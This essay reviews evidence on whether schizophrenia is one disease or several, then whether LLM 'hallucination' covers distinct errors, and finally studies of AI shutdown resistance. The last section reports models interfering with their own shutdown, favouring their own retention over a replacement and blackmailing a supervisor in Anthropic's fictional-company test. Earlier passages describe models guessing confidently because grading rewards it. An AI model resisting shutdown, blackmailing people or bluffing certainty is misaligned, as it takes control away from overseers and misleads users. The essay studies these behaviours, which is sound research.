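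Most patients develop seizures, abnormal movements or reduced consciousness within days or weeks. In 5% to 10% the symptoms stay mainly psychiatric, and nearly half of all patients first receive a psychiatric diagnosis. Doctors confirm the disease by testing the spinal fluid for antibodies against the receptor's NR1 subunit, now usually called GluN1. Blood tests miss about 15% of patients and can be positive in healthy people. Across 18 studies, about 1% of people with psychiatric disorders had the antibodies in their blood, as did about 1% of controls. Doctors treat the disease by removing any tumour and suppressing the immune response. About 80% of patients recover substantially, though psychiatric symptoms can last for many months.

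Few people with a first psychotic episode have this disease. In the study with the least selection bias, researchers tested the spinal fluid of 105 consecutive patients and found no antibodies, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues also report a pooled rate of 5.3% (26 of 491 samples), but doctors are more likely to take spinal fluid from patients they suspect of having encephalitis. The rate can be low even among suspected cases. *Prevalence of anti-NMDA receptor antibodies among adult patients presenting with first-episode psychosis* reports that doctors in Hong Kong tested 109 patients because they suspected the disease, and two had it.

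The number of new cases suggests an even lower figure. Each year, 1.2 to 2 people per million develop the encephalitis. Jongsma and colleagues (2019) put the yearly incidence of all psychotic disorders at about 266 per million, so even if every case of the encephalitis began as psychosis, it would account for less than 1% of new psychosis cases.

### Why the remainder may not split

These discoveries show that a diagnosis based on symptoms can miss a disease with a specific cause and its own treatment. In one study, 14% of patients recovering from the encephalitis temporarily met the criteria for schizophrenia when assessors did not know their neurological history. Doctors therefore have good reason to examine the spinal fluid of patients whose psychosis is unusual.

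The remaining cases will not necessarily turn out to be separate diseases too. When researchers find a specific cause, doctors give those patients another diagnosis, so the label "schizophrenia" stays with patients in whom such searches have failed. The successes are also easier to remember. Few people now cite Robertson's bacillus, though it was just as specific a proposal as the spirochete.

Both diseases also cause detectable abnormalities that most patients with schizophrenia lack. More than 80% of people with anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis have abnormal spinal fluid, usually with extra white blood cells. Only 2% of the 105 first-episode patients had extra white cells. Some of these patients could still have another disease of this kind, but it would have to be rare or cause different abnormalities.

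### What each reading predicts

Howes and Kapur's final common pathway is the best-known version of the one-disease reading, although they claimed it only for psychosis. *The indirect pathway hypothesis of schizophrenia* (Vázquez-Borsetti, 2026) offers a version based on a brain circuit. Certain cells in the striatum limit how much information the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, passes to the cortex. Oxygen shortage at birth, which raises the risk of schizophrenia about fourfold, may damage these cells, and dopamine suppresses them through D2 receptors. Too much information would then reach the cortex and produce hallucinations or delusions. Antipsychotics reverse the suppression. Vázquez-Borsetti considers the rival hypotheses compatible because they concern linked parts of the same loop, but applies the circuit hypothesis to "at least a subgroup" of patients.

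Other researchers expect wide variation between individuals. *A narrative review of nosology and the concept of schizophrenia* (de Mello, Gadelha and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 papers on the diagnosis, most of them critical of it. One of these papers describes schizophrenia as a group of disorders with endless combinations of genetic, cellular and environmental causes.

| Reading | Drug response | Genetics | Brain measures |
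|---|---|---|---|
| One disease | A drug that acts on the shared step helps nearly everyone | Different variants affect the same late step | Nearly all patients have the same abnormality |
| Several diseases | Patients fall into groups, and a test can predict who will respond | Different groups carry different variants | Separate clusters appear again in new samples |
| Many small causes | Response varies by degree | Many variants of small effect, shared with other disorders | Values overlap, with no natural gaps |

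Differences in drug response are hard to explain if schizophrenia is strictly one disease. *Genetic risk for treatment resistant schizophrenia and corresponding variation in dopamine synthesis* (Eisenberg, Blackman and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of patients do not respond adequately to drugs that block D2 receptors.

### Type A and type B

In 2014 Oliver Howes and Shitij Kapur used this difference to divide patients into two types in *Diagnostic classification and schizophrenia*. In type A, the striatum makes and releases too much dopamine, while in type B, dopamine is normal. Only type A patients should respond to D2 blockers. If a test could identify type B patients at the start of the illness, doctors could give them clozapine without first losing time on other drugs that don't work.

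Crow had earlier proposed a similar division. *Seminal contributions of Timothy J. Crow* describes his two disease processes, one involving dopamine and positive symptoms and the other involving negative symptoms and changes in brain structure. Crow started from symptoms, while Howes and Kapur start from dopamine and response to treatment.

Their strongest evidence is a PET study in which patients who had responded to treatment had higher dopamine synthesis than those who had not, with an effect size above 1.1. The non-responders had about the same levels as healthy people. Each group had only 12 people, but later work is consistent with this result. *Neuroimaging in schizophrenia* describes a study of first-episode patients who had never taken antipsychotics, in which those with higher dopamine synthesis improved more on a drug that acts on D2 receptors. Eisenberg and colleagues note that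 some studies of treatment-resistant patients have found synthesis below normal, which would require broadening the definition of type B.

We would expect dopamine to be linked to drug response even if it varied smoothly from patient to patient, so the link does not establish two types. Charting everyone's dopamine levels may not settle the question either, because two bell curves of equal width merge into a single hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. With a gap of 1.1 standard deviations, there would be one hump even if both types were real. Howes and Kapur cite a two-humped distribution, but it is of dopamine's breakdown products, which are only an indirect measure of activity in the brain.

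They also cite a scan that correctly identified 89% of patients (its sensitivity) and 94% of healthy people (its specificity). That sensitivity fits poorly with their own proposal. If a quarter of patients have normal dopamine, a dopamine test with 94% specificity should detect at most about 77% of all patients. Either the study included few type B patients or the scan's accuracy won't hold up in a larger group.

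Howes returned to the proposal in 2025 with Bukala and other colleagues. In *The hypothesis of biologically based subtypes of schizophrenia*, they state that the differences should be present from the start of the illness. The figures on drug response fit this only partly. *Radiomic Analysis of Striatal [18F]FDOPA PET Imaging in Patients with Psychosis* reports that a third of patients do not respond to first-line drugs, and that about a fifth of all patients fail to respond from the outset. That leaves roughly one patient in eight who seems to become resistant later, perhaps because the brain adapts to the drugs.

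The 2025 paper also contains a better test than the original. Howes and colleagues now say that the hypothesis would fail if patients with raised striatal dopamine did not respond to antipsychotics. Researchers can test this by scanning patients before treatment and then seeing whether they respond. In 2014 Howes and Kapur wrote that finding a dopamine abnormality in type B patients would refute the hypothesis, but type B is defined by normal dopamine, so a patient with an abnormality would not belong to it.

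The rest of the hypothesis is less definite. Howes and colleagues recall proposing that glutamate problems underlie type B, but the 2014 paper named glutamate as the leading candidate and said it was too early to choose. They also allow for undiscovered types C and D. Unless someone specifies in advance how to recognise patients of such types, researchers could explain away any unexpected result by adding another type.

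### Clusters in brain scans

Other researchers used an algorithm to look for the groups. *Neurostructural subgroup in 4291 individuals with schizophrenia* reports an analysis of brain structure in 4,222 patients and 7,038 healthy people. The team split the patients into two halves and ran the algorithm on each. Sorting patients into two subtypes gave the most consistent result, and 91.3% of patients received the same label both times.

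This shows that the sorting is repeatable, but not that there are two diseases. An algorithm that sorted people into tall and short would also be highly consistent, although height has no gap in the middle. The team inferred the course of each subtype from single scans of different people, so nobody has watched a patient follow either course. Van Haren (2026) points out in *Does Biological Subtyping of Brain Structure in Schizophrenia Bring Us Personalized Psychiatry?* that brain-imaging findings vary widely among patients and overlap heavily.

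The B-SNIP project used cognitive tests and measures of brain activity as well, and included people with bipolar disorder who had been psychotic. *The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum* describes the three "biotypes" it found, each of which contained people with different diagnoses. The project also found a continuum of cognitive severity that loosely follows the range from bipolar psychosis to schizophrenia. If the biotypes are real diseases, they are not subtypes of schizophrenia, and psychiatrists would have to redraw the boundary between schizophrenia and other disorders as well as the divisions within it.

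### Hundreds of common variants and a few rare ones

Schizophrenia is highly heritable, which means genetic differences account for much of the variation in risk within a population. Very little of that variation comes from any one gene. Trubetskoy and colleagues (2022) compared 76,755 patients with 243,649 other people and found common variants associated with schizophrenia in 287 regions of the genome. Most of these variants change the odds by less than 10%. Researchers can combine thousands of them into a polygenic score, but even the 1% of people with the highest scores have about 5.6 times the odds of everyone else, which is a lifetime risk of about 4% if the general risk is 0.7%.

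A few rare variants raise the risk of schizophrenia much more. About a quarter of people with the 22q11.2 deletion, who are missing one copy of several dozen genes on chromosome 22, develop schizophrenia. But only about 0.3% of people with schizophrenia have the deletion, and damaging variants in the gene *GRIN2A* are even rarer.

Many of the variants also raise the risk of other disorders. Jim van Os and Shitij Kapur (2009), in *Schizophrenia*, described a genetic vulnerability partly shared with bipolar disorder. Later studies estimated the genetic correlation between the two disorders at about 0.7. A correlation of 0 would mean no overlap in the effects of common variants, and 1 would mean that their effects were the same apart from size.

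Several diseases could produce much the same figures, so this evidence for many small causes is weaker than it looks. If a variant raised the odds by 50% in a disease that accounted for a tenth of patients, a study of all patients would show an increase of only about 5%. To distinguish the two explanations, geneticists would have to check whether patients with one set of variants tend to lack another.

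People with the 22q11.2 deletion provide a more direct test. Davies and colleagues (2020) studied 962 of them and found that schizophrenia had developed in 33% of those in the top tenth of polygenic scores and 9% of those in the bottom tenth. The deletion and many small variants elsewhere in the genome seem to act together. If the deletion caused a separate disease, those variants might make little difference to who fell ill.

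The most plausible account combines parts of the three readings. Many small causes, and occasionally a large one, raise the risk of schizophrenia. These causes probably lead to excess dopamine in most patients with psychosis, but may not in a minority. Treatment resistance is the best evidence for this exception, but there is still little evidence that the minority has a separate disease.

### Kendler's pluralism and how to test it

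Kenneth Kendler, who later criticised the dopamine hypothesis with Kenneth Schaffner, argued in 2005 that psychiatry should stop waiting for a simple answer. *Dualism and its place in a philosophical structure for psychiatry* quotes his eight theses. One is that psychiatrists can expect "no more 'spirochete-like' discoveries" that explain a disorder in simple terms. Another is that they should prefer combining several kinds of explanation (explanatory pluralism) to searching for one basic kind, especially a purely biological one. Two years later, Dalmau and colleagues identified the NMDA receptor antibodies. That was a spirochete-like discovery, but it explains the illness of so few patients that Kendler's forecast still holds for most of schizophrenia.

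In a 2012 paper, *The dappled nature of causes of psychiatric illness*, Kendler sorted known risk factors into 11 categories, from molecular genetics to culture. He found that the causes of schizophrenia, depression and alcohol dependence were spread across many of them. He also held that causes run in both directions between mind and brain. In Kapur's account of delusions, dopamine may explain why an idea seems important, but only the patient's experience explains its content, so one level of explanation may not be enough.

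One objection to pluralism is that it can let a field avoid ruling anything out. The psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi made this complaint about the older "biopsychosocial" model, which in his view let clinicians emphasise whatever they liked. *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* describes a related proposal, in which a theory explains an idealised case of a disorder and real patients resemble it to varying degrees. No cause in such a model has to be present in every patient, so a single patient who lacks one is not evidence against the model. Robertson's account of general paresis also had several causes, including syphilis, alcohol and diet, but it was wrong, and adding more causes would not have improved it.

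Kendler asked for pluralism that was "empirically rigorous", and his criticism of the dopamine hypothesis shows that he was willing to reject an explanation. But to make their account testable, pluralists have to state in advance which patients a cause affects, how much those patients should improve without it, and what result would remove it from the list. The second aspirin trial by Weiser and colleagues came close to meeting this standard, because it tested only patients with signs of inflammation, the group that should have benefited. Its negative result should lead a pluralist to give less weight to the idea that aspirin-sensitive inflammation maintains symptoms in these patients.

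When researchers can't remove a cause, such as a gene, they can compare how well models with and without it predict outcomes in new patients. If including the cause doesn't improve the predictions, its place in the model isn't justified. Claims that causes act together need to be tested too. Davies and colleagues could have found that polygenic scores made no difference among people with the deletion, which would have removed much of the support for the idea that large and small genetic causes combine.

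## Confident false statements: one label for several AI errors

It is still unclear whether schizophrenia is several diseases, but "hallucination" in language models almost certainly covers several kinds of error. Researchers use the word loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, checked 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Few distinguished such errors from answers that express uncertainty.

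### Four routes to a false answer

A model may get a fact wrong because it appears too rarely in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

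A model may also guess because training has rewarded guessing. If training penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", a model that assigns a 30% probability to a date scores higher on average by stating it.

A familiar name can also lead a model to give a false answer. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. When they asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined to name a paper.

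Finally, the model may misuse text in its prompt. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "contextual override", in which the model follows the prompt and ignores what it has learned. If a search tool returns a page with old opening hours, the model may repeat them even though it would have given the right ones without the page. The model can also misread a good source. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) traces some false summaries and translations to this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests whether a model makes up a value missing from a supplied document.

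### From facts seen once to a minimum error rate

Kalai and colleagues wanted to explain why a model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. The model could avoid false statements by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting its training text. But the goal of the first stage of training is to match how often different statements occur in the language.

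The argument compares writing with a sorting task. All plausible statements are divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). The task is to label items as valid or not, when half come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labeled valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise.

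The sorting can go wrong by accepting errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it will write one of them at least a tenth of the time. It can also go wrong by rejecting valid statements. If it rejects a tenth of the training text, and its probabilities match the text overall, about a tenth of its own output must also consist of statements below the threshold. When errors vastly outnumber valid statements, valid ones can fill very little of that tenth, so nearly all of it is errors. Valid statements and errors each make up half of the test, so the sorting error counts double:

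error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their frequency in the training text. Training tends to keep this gap small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

Sorting fails when facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that has never read the date can only guess. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often this will happen. The share of items that have appeared exactly once so far is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. This estimate uses the facts seen once to predict errors on facts never seen, so a model could remember every birthday it had read once and still make the predicted number of errors on the others.

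Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times (N), and 20% of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates. With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem then gives

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% minus δ of the time. With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to just under 8%. The usual summary, that a model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% are seen only once, is therefore an approximation for very large collections. For those collections, the minimum can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also show that a model with δ = 0 could keep its errors to about 20%.

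The 20% must be a share of statements, not of people. If a text mentions 20 people's birthdays once and 80 people's ten times each, 20% of the people appear once, but they account for only 20 of 820 statements, or 2.4%. The error rate also depends on users asking about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, though its δ would be large. The underlying definition of a fact is also narrow. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2024 version of the theory defines a fact as whatever the documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that was missing from Wikipedia.

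Not all errors are about rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. A model receives that word in chunks such as "EEP", not as individual letters. The related model R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought, correctly finds one D.

### Why models still guess after post-training

Kalai and colleagues separately claim that post-training does not remove these errors because developers train models to score well on tests that reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. On the nine, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance.

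They propose telling the model in advance how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, an arithmetic error). A model that is 30% sure would then lose 1.8 points on average by answering, whereas it would gain 0.3 under ordinary grading.

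This argument about incentives is convincing, but it does not measure how many false answers those incentives have caused. To measure that, developers would have to train the same model under both kinds of grading. Comparisons between successive models do show that the tendency to guess can change without much change in knowledge. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Anthropic also found that another model, Claude Opus 5, surprisingly often sounded certain of answers that it actually doubted. The model could have expressed its doubt in such cases, so better knowledge is not the only possible remedy.

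### Familiar names and the default refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer a question. They broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns that each correspond to a recognisable idea, and followed how the features affected one another.

When given only the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model filled in pickleball, although it did not recognise the name. When asked the same thing in a chat, it replied that it could not find such a person. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress them, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name leaves them active, so the model declines.

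The researchers then changed the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model sound uncertain. But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline to answer the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

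The Karpathy error fits the same account. His name weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model seems not to have been able to recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer, so recognising his name had apparently been enough to trigger an answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals for known and unknown names. An earlier workshop version of the paper reports that changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. Together with the Anthropic study, this is good evidence that a false signal of familiarity can cause a hallucination. Neither study shows how many hallucinations it causes. The Anthropic researchers also chose prompts on which their method had worked, and the model they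 studied is now old.

### How much each mechanism contributes

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but cannot retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two of the four were reversed, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played.

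The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without a chain of thought, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rarity mainly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% from the least-visited. Of those stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% and 63.3%, respectively.

These results need not conflict with Kalai and colleagues' theory, which emphasizes rare facts, because the two concern different facts. Wikipedia articles are among the texts a model is most likely to learn well, unlike a local obituary that is the only source for someone's birthday. Calderon and colleagues also set a high standard for knowing a fact, which increases the number of recall failures.

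A model may fail to combine facts that it can recall separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight model setups on 2,925 questions in which a strong association could distract from a detail that decided the answer. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many of the errors occurred even when the model could answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

Kim and colleagues used a simpler test on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They repeated each question that a model had got wrong, using different wordings, instructions and settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. Semantic illusions made up 62% of the failed questions and confabulations 36%. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model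 to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and cases of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. A single unsure reply among the many versions was enough to change the label, so the drop does not show that the instruction would prevent nearly all confabulations in ordinary use.

Remedies also work differently depending on whether the model seems to have the fact.

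| Remedy | Model seems to have the fact | Fact seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (Calderon and colleagues) | 40% to 65% of unrecalled facts recovered | 5% to 20% recovered |
| Seven methods that use signs of uncertainty (Kim and colleagues) | 29.5% of detected errors corrected | 3.9% corrected |
| Methods that supply outside knowledge (Kim and colleagues) | More than for missing facts | About 20% corrected |

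The last row is surprising, since outside knowledge should help most when a fact is missing. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often fail to supply the fact the model lacks. They also found that detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest "hallucination" scores to answers that expressed doubt. Combining all three kinds of answer into a single score would make such a detector look better at finding confident errors than it is.

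### Error rates at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so scores run from −100 to 100. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and scores 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best models scored only slightly above 0. The questions have not become easier since, because v1.1 dropped those that models had already mastered.

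The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. Fable 5.2 has the best score, but its hallucination rate works out at somewhat over half. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model with a low rate seldom guesses when it lacks the answer, but it may not know much. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. The score and the rate can rise together because the scoring rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong.

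AI models still get some easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best result of 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. When a model usually answers such a question correctly, a missing fact does not explain its occasional errors.

How well a model recalls facts is also a poor guide to how well it sticks to a source. In the blog CodingFleet's comparison of older models, Claude Opus 4.7 came second on AA-Omniscience, but on a test of summarising supplied documents it made errors 12.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

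### Rivals, stages or different errors

A rare fact, a reward for guessing and a familiar name can all contribute to the same false answer. In the Karpathy case, the model could not retrieve a paper of his, and his name suppressed the usual refusal. Post-training probably affects how easily a name can suppress a refusal. These mechanisms are stages of one process, and either supplying a real paper or strengthening the refusal could have prevented the error. Kalai and colleagues' two claims fit together in the same way. The bound explains why a model lacks some answers, which it then guesses because the grading rewards guessing.

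A model that repeats an outdated page may have already learned the right answer, and teaching it more facts would not help if it always follows the page. Failures of recall also need their own remedy, since the model has learned the fact but fails to produce it.

The errors under this label need different treatment, so the label is worth splitting. Doctors separated general paresis from other madness for much the same reason. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 agreed that it should be distinguished from uncertainty, though only four said they had done so in their own work.

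The line between confabulation and semantic illusion is less firm than the line between general paresis and other disorders. Trying more wordings can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the label depends partly on how many wordings the researchers tried. The labels became fairly stable after about ten wordings. But for a typical semantic illusion, the model was right on only 13% to 17% of the wordings, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

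Someone deciding whether to trust a model with legal or medical questions still needs the total rate of confident false answers, whatever their causes. Developers who want to lower that rate can test each error in a sample by separately rewording the question, allowing "I don't know", supplying the missing fact or removing a misleading source. More than one of these changes will fix some errors, so the shares of errors fixed by each change will overlap.

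## Models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail

A confusing instruction, role-play or persistence at a task could lead a language model to interfere with its own shutdown or threaten to expose someone's affair. People are more likely to look for a motive, most obviously self-preservation, behind these actions than behind a false answer, which they usually treat as an error.

The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a model knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising it. A filter that blocks destructive actions until a person approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately evading oversight may evade the filter too.

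### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research gave models a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's later results from thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Even when explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown, some models did so in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%). The rate varied widely between models and depended on the wording and position of the instruction. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though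 OpenAI, for example, trains its models to give the system prompt more weight.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of the arguments about shutdown, gives Palisade's results for the most resistant models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that it applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". The 97% figure is higher than all of these, presumably because it comes from a version of the experiment with the instruction in the system prompt.

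### Clarifying which instruction comes first

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the setting and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did. The model complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. If it tried to save its answers first, that counted as non-compliance.

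| Version of the setting | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The researchers also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and saw no resistance.

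Gemini's chain of thought suggested why it failed to comply despite the advance instruction. In these failures, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its work. In 89% of them, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge.

A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, later repeated part of the work on o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs when given Palisade's instruction to allow it, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own tests. It never resisted in 100 runs with instructions based on DeepMind's. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so DeepMind's larger samples are better evidence that resistance had almost disappeared.

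Some resistance to shutdown remained after Palisade clarified its instructions. Palisade's wording also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when DeepMind tried it in its own setting. The two groups' results therefore differ partly because they gave the models different instructions. They also tested different models, and DeepMind did not test Grok 4, which had been the hardest to stop.

The clarification test is an intervention, so it is much better evidence about causes than a model's own account of its behaviour. It shows that, in this setting, resistance in these three models depended on the unclear priority between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown. It does not show whether the firm instruction settled a real uncertainty or outweighed a preference that the models still have. The success of D2 blockers left a similar question open.

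The new wording also made two changes at once. It set the priority, and it added an instruction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by stopping all action. DeepMind's count of non-compliance therefore included some attempts to comply.

The last row of the table is better evidence against a survival drive, because that condition removes the conflict without adding a stronger command. If Gemini strongly preferred to keep running regardless of its task, it should sometimes have resisted shutdown after finishing, but it never did. A weak preference could still exist, as Google DeepMind accepts.

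The warning about replacement is harder to interpret. It made no difference once the priority was clear, but a model that treats the scenario as a puzzle may not believe it will be replaced. In 2025 Palisade had added a similar warning, that the model would never run again, to a weaker instruction, and resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. The threat may matter when the instructions leave the priority unclear, or it may have made the scene more like a story about a rogue AI. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

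### Finishing the task as a reason to stay on

Long before these experiments, theorists of AI risk predicted that capable systems would resist shutdown. Their argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A system can't win a game, run a factory or finish a set of maths problems once it is switched off, so it may try to stay on even if its training didn't give it survival as a goal in itself.

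In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, a critic argued that the models had resisted shutdown because they recognised that avoiding it would help with their task, but that this reason was too weak to override a clear instruction. On this view, clarifying the instruction stops the behaviour but leaves the reasoning in place. The critic also doubted that developers could write such a clarification for every harmful action that might help with a task.

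One of the DeepMind authors replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because stopping would keep it from completing the task in its prompt. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself in any setting. The author thought instruction-following and the narrow kind could fully explain the results, and no longer counted the study as evidence for the general kind.

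They also disagreed about how much the difference matters. The author was more afraid of long-term goals that nobody had given the model, because whoever writes a goal into the prompt can also tell the model there to put human control first. The critic replied that a model that concludes in every session that staying on is useful will behave much like one with a lasting goal of self-preservation.

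The critic is right that the two explanations are compatible. In Rothman and Greenland's terms, the unfinished task, the unclear priority and the reasoning that connects shutdown with failure are slices of the same causal pie. Removing the unclear priority can prevent nearly every case even if the reasoning is also a cause. The author is right that the experiment gives little evidence of a goal that persists across settings. Such a goal should have led the models to resist shutdown after the task was over too, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied then.

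Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that we can learn much from this about whether future systems would resist while causing a catastrophe. He points out that Palisade used one harmless task, that strong resistance after clear instructions came largely from Grok 4, and that DeepMind's wording eliminated resistance in other models. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the percentages. But the success of clear instructions is only limited reassurance, because someone had to foresee the conflict and write them. Without them, three of the most capable models Palisade tested resisted nearly every time.

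In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to measure self-preservation in models that had no unfinished task. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same test scores twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

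Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without a chain of thought. Biased models brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they were in the role of the existing system, but dismissed them when they were in the role of the replacement.

An unfinished task can't explain this result, but self-preservation is only one of the remaining explanations. A model that argues for whichever side it is given would also get a high score, and when it plays the replacement, it has no existing position to preserve. Reasoning for longer also reduced the bias. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason scored 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version. If the models had been carefully working out how to survive, we might expect more reasoning to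 strengthen the bias.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's blackmail experiment, also from 2025, put Claude 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model could learn from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The original scenario gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, so blackmail could have been a way to pursue it. Anthropic therefore removed the explicit goal and specified that the replacement model would share the current model's priorities. Most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail. The unclear priority in Palisade's maths task cannot explain this, because these models had no unfinished assignment to protect.

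The models gave several reasons. Some argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement would have the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of an inherent wish to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup, but it could not tell how much each contributed.

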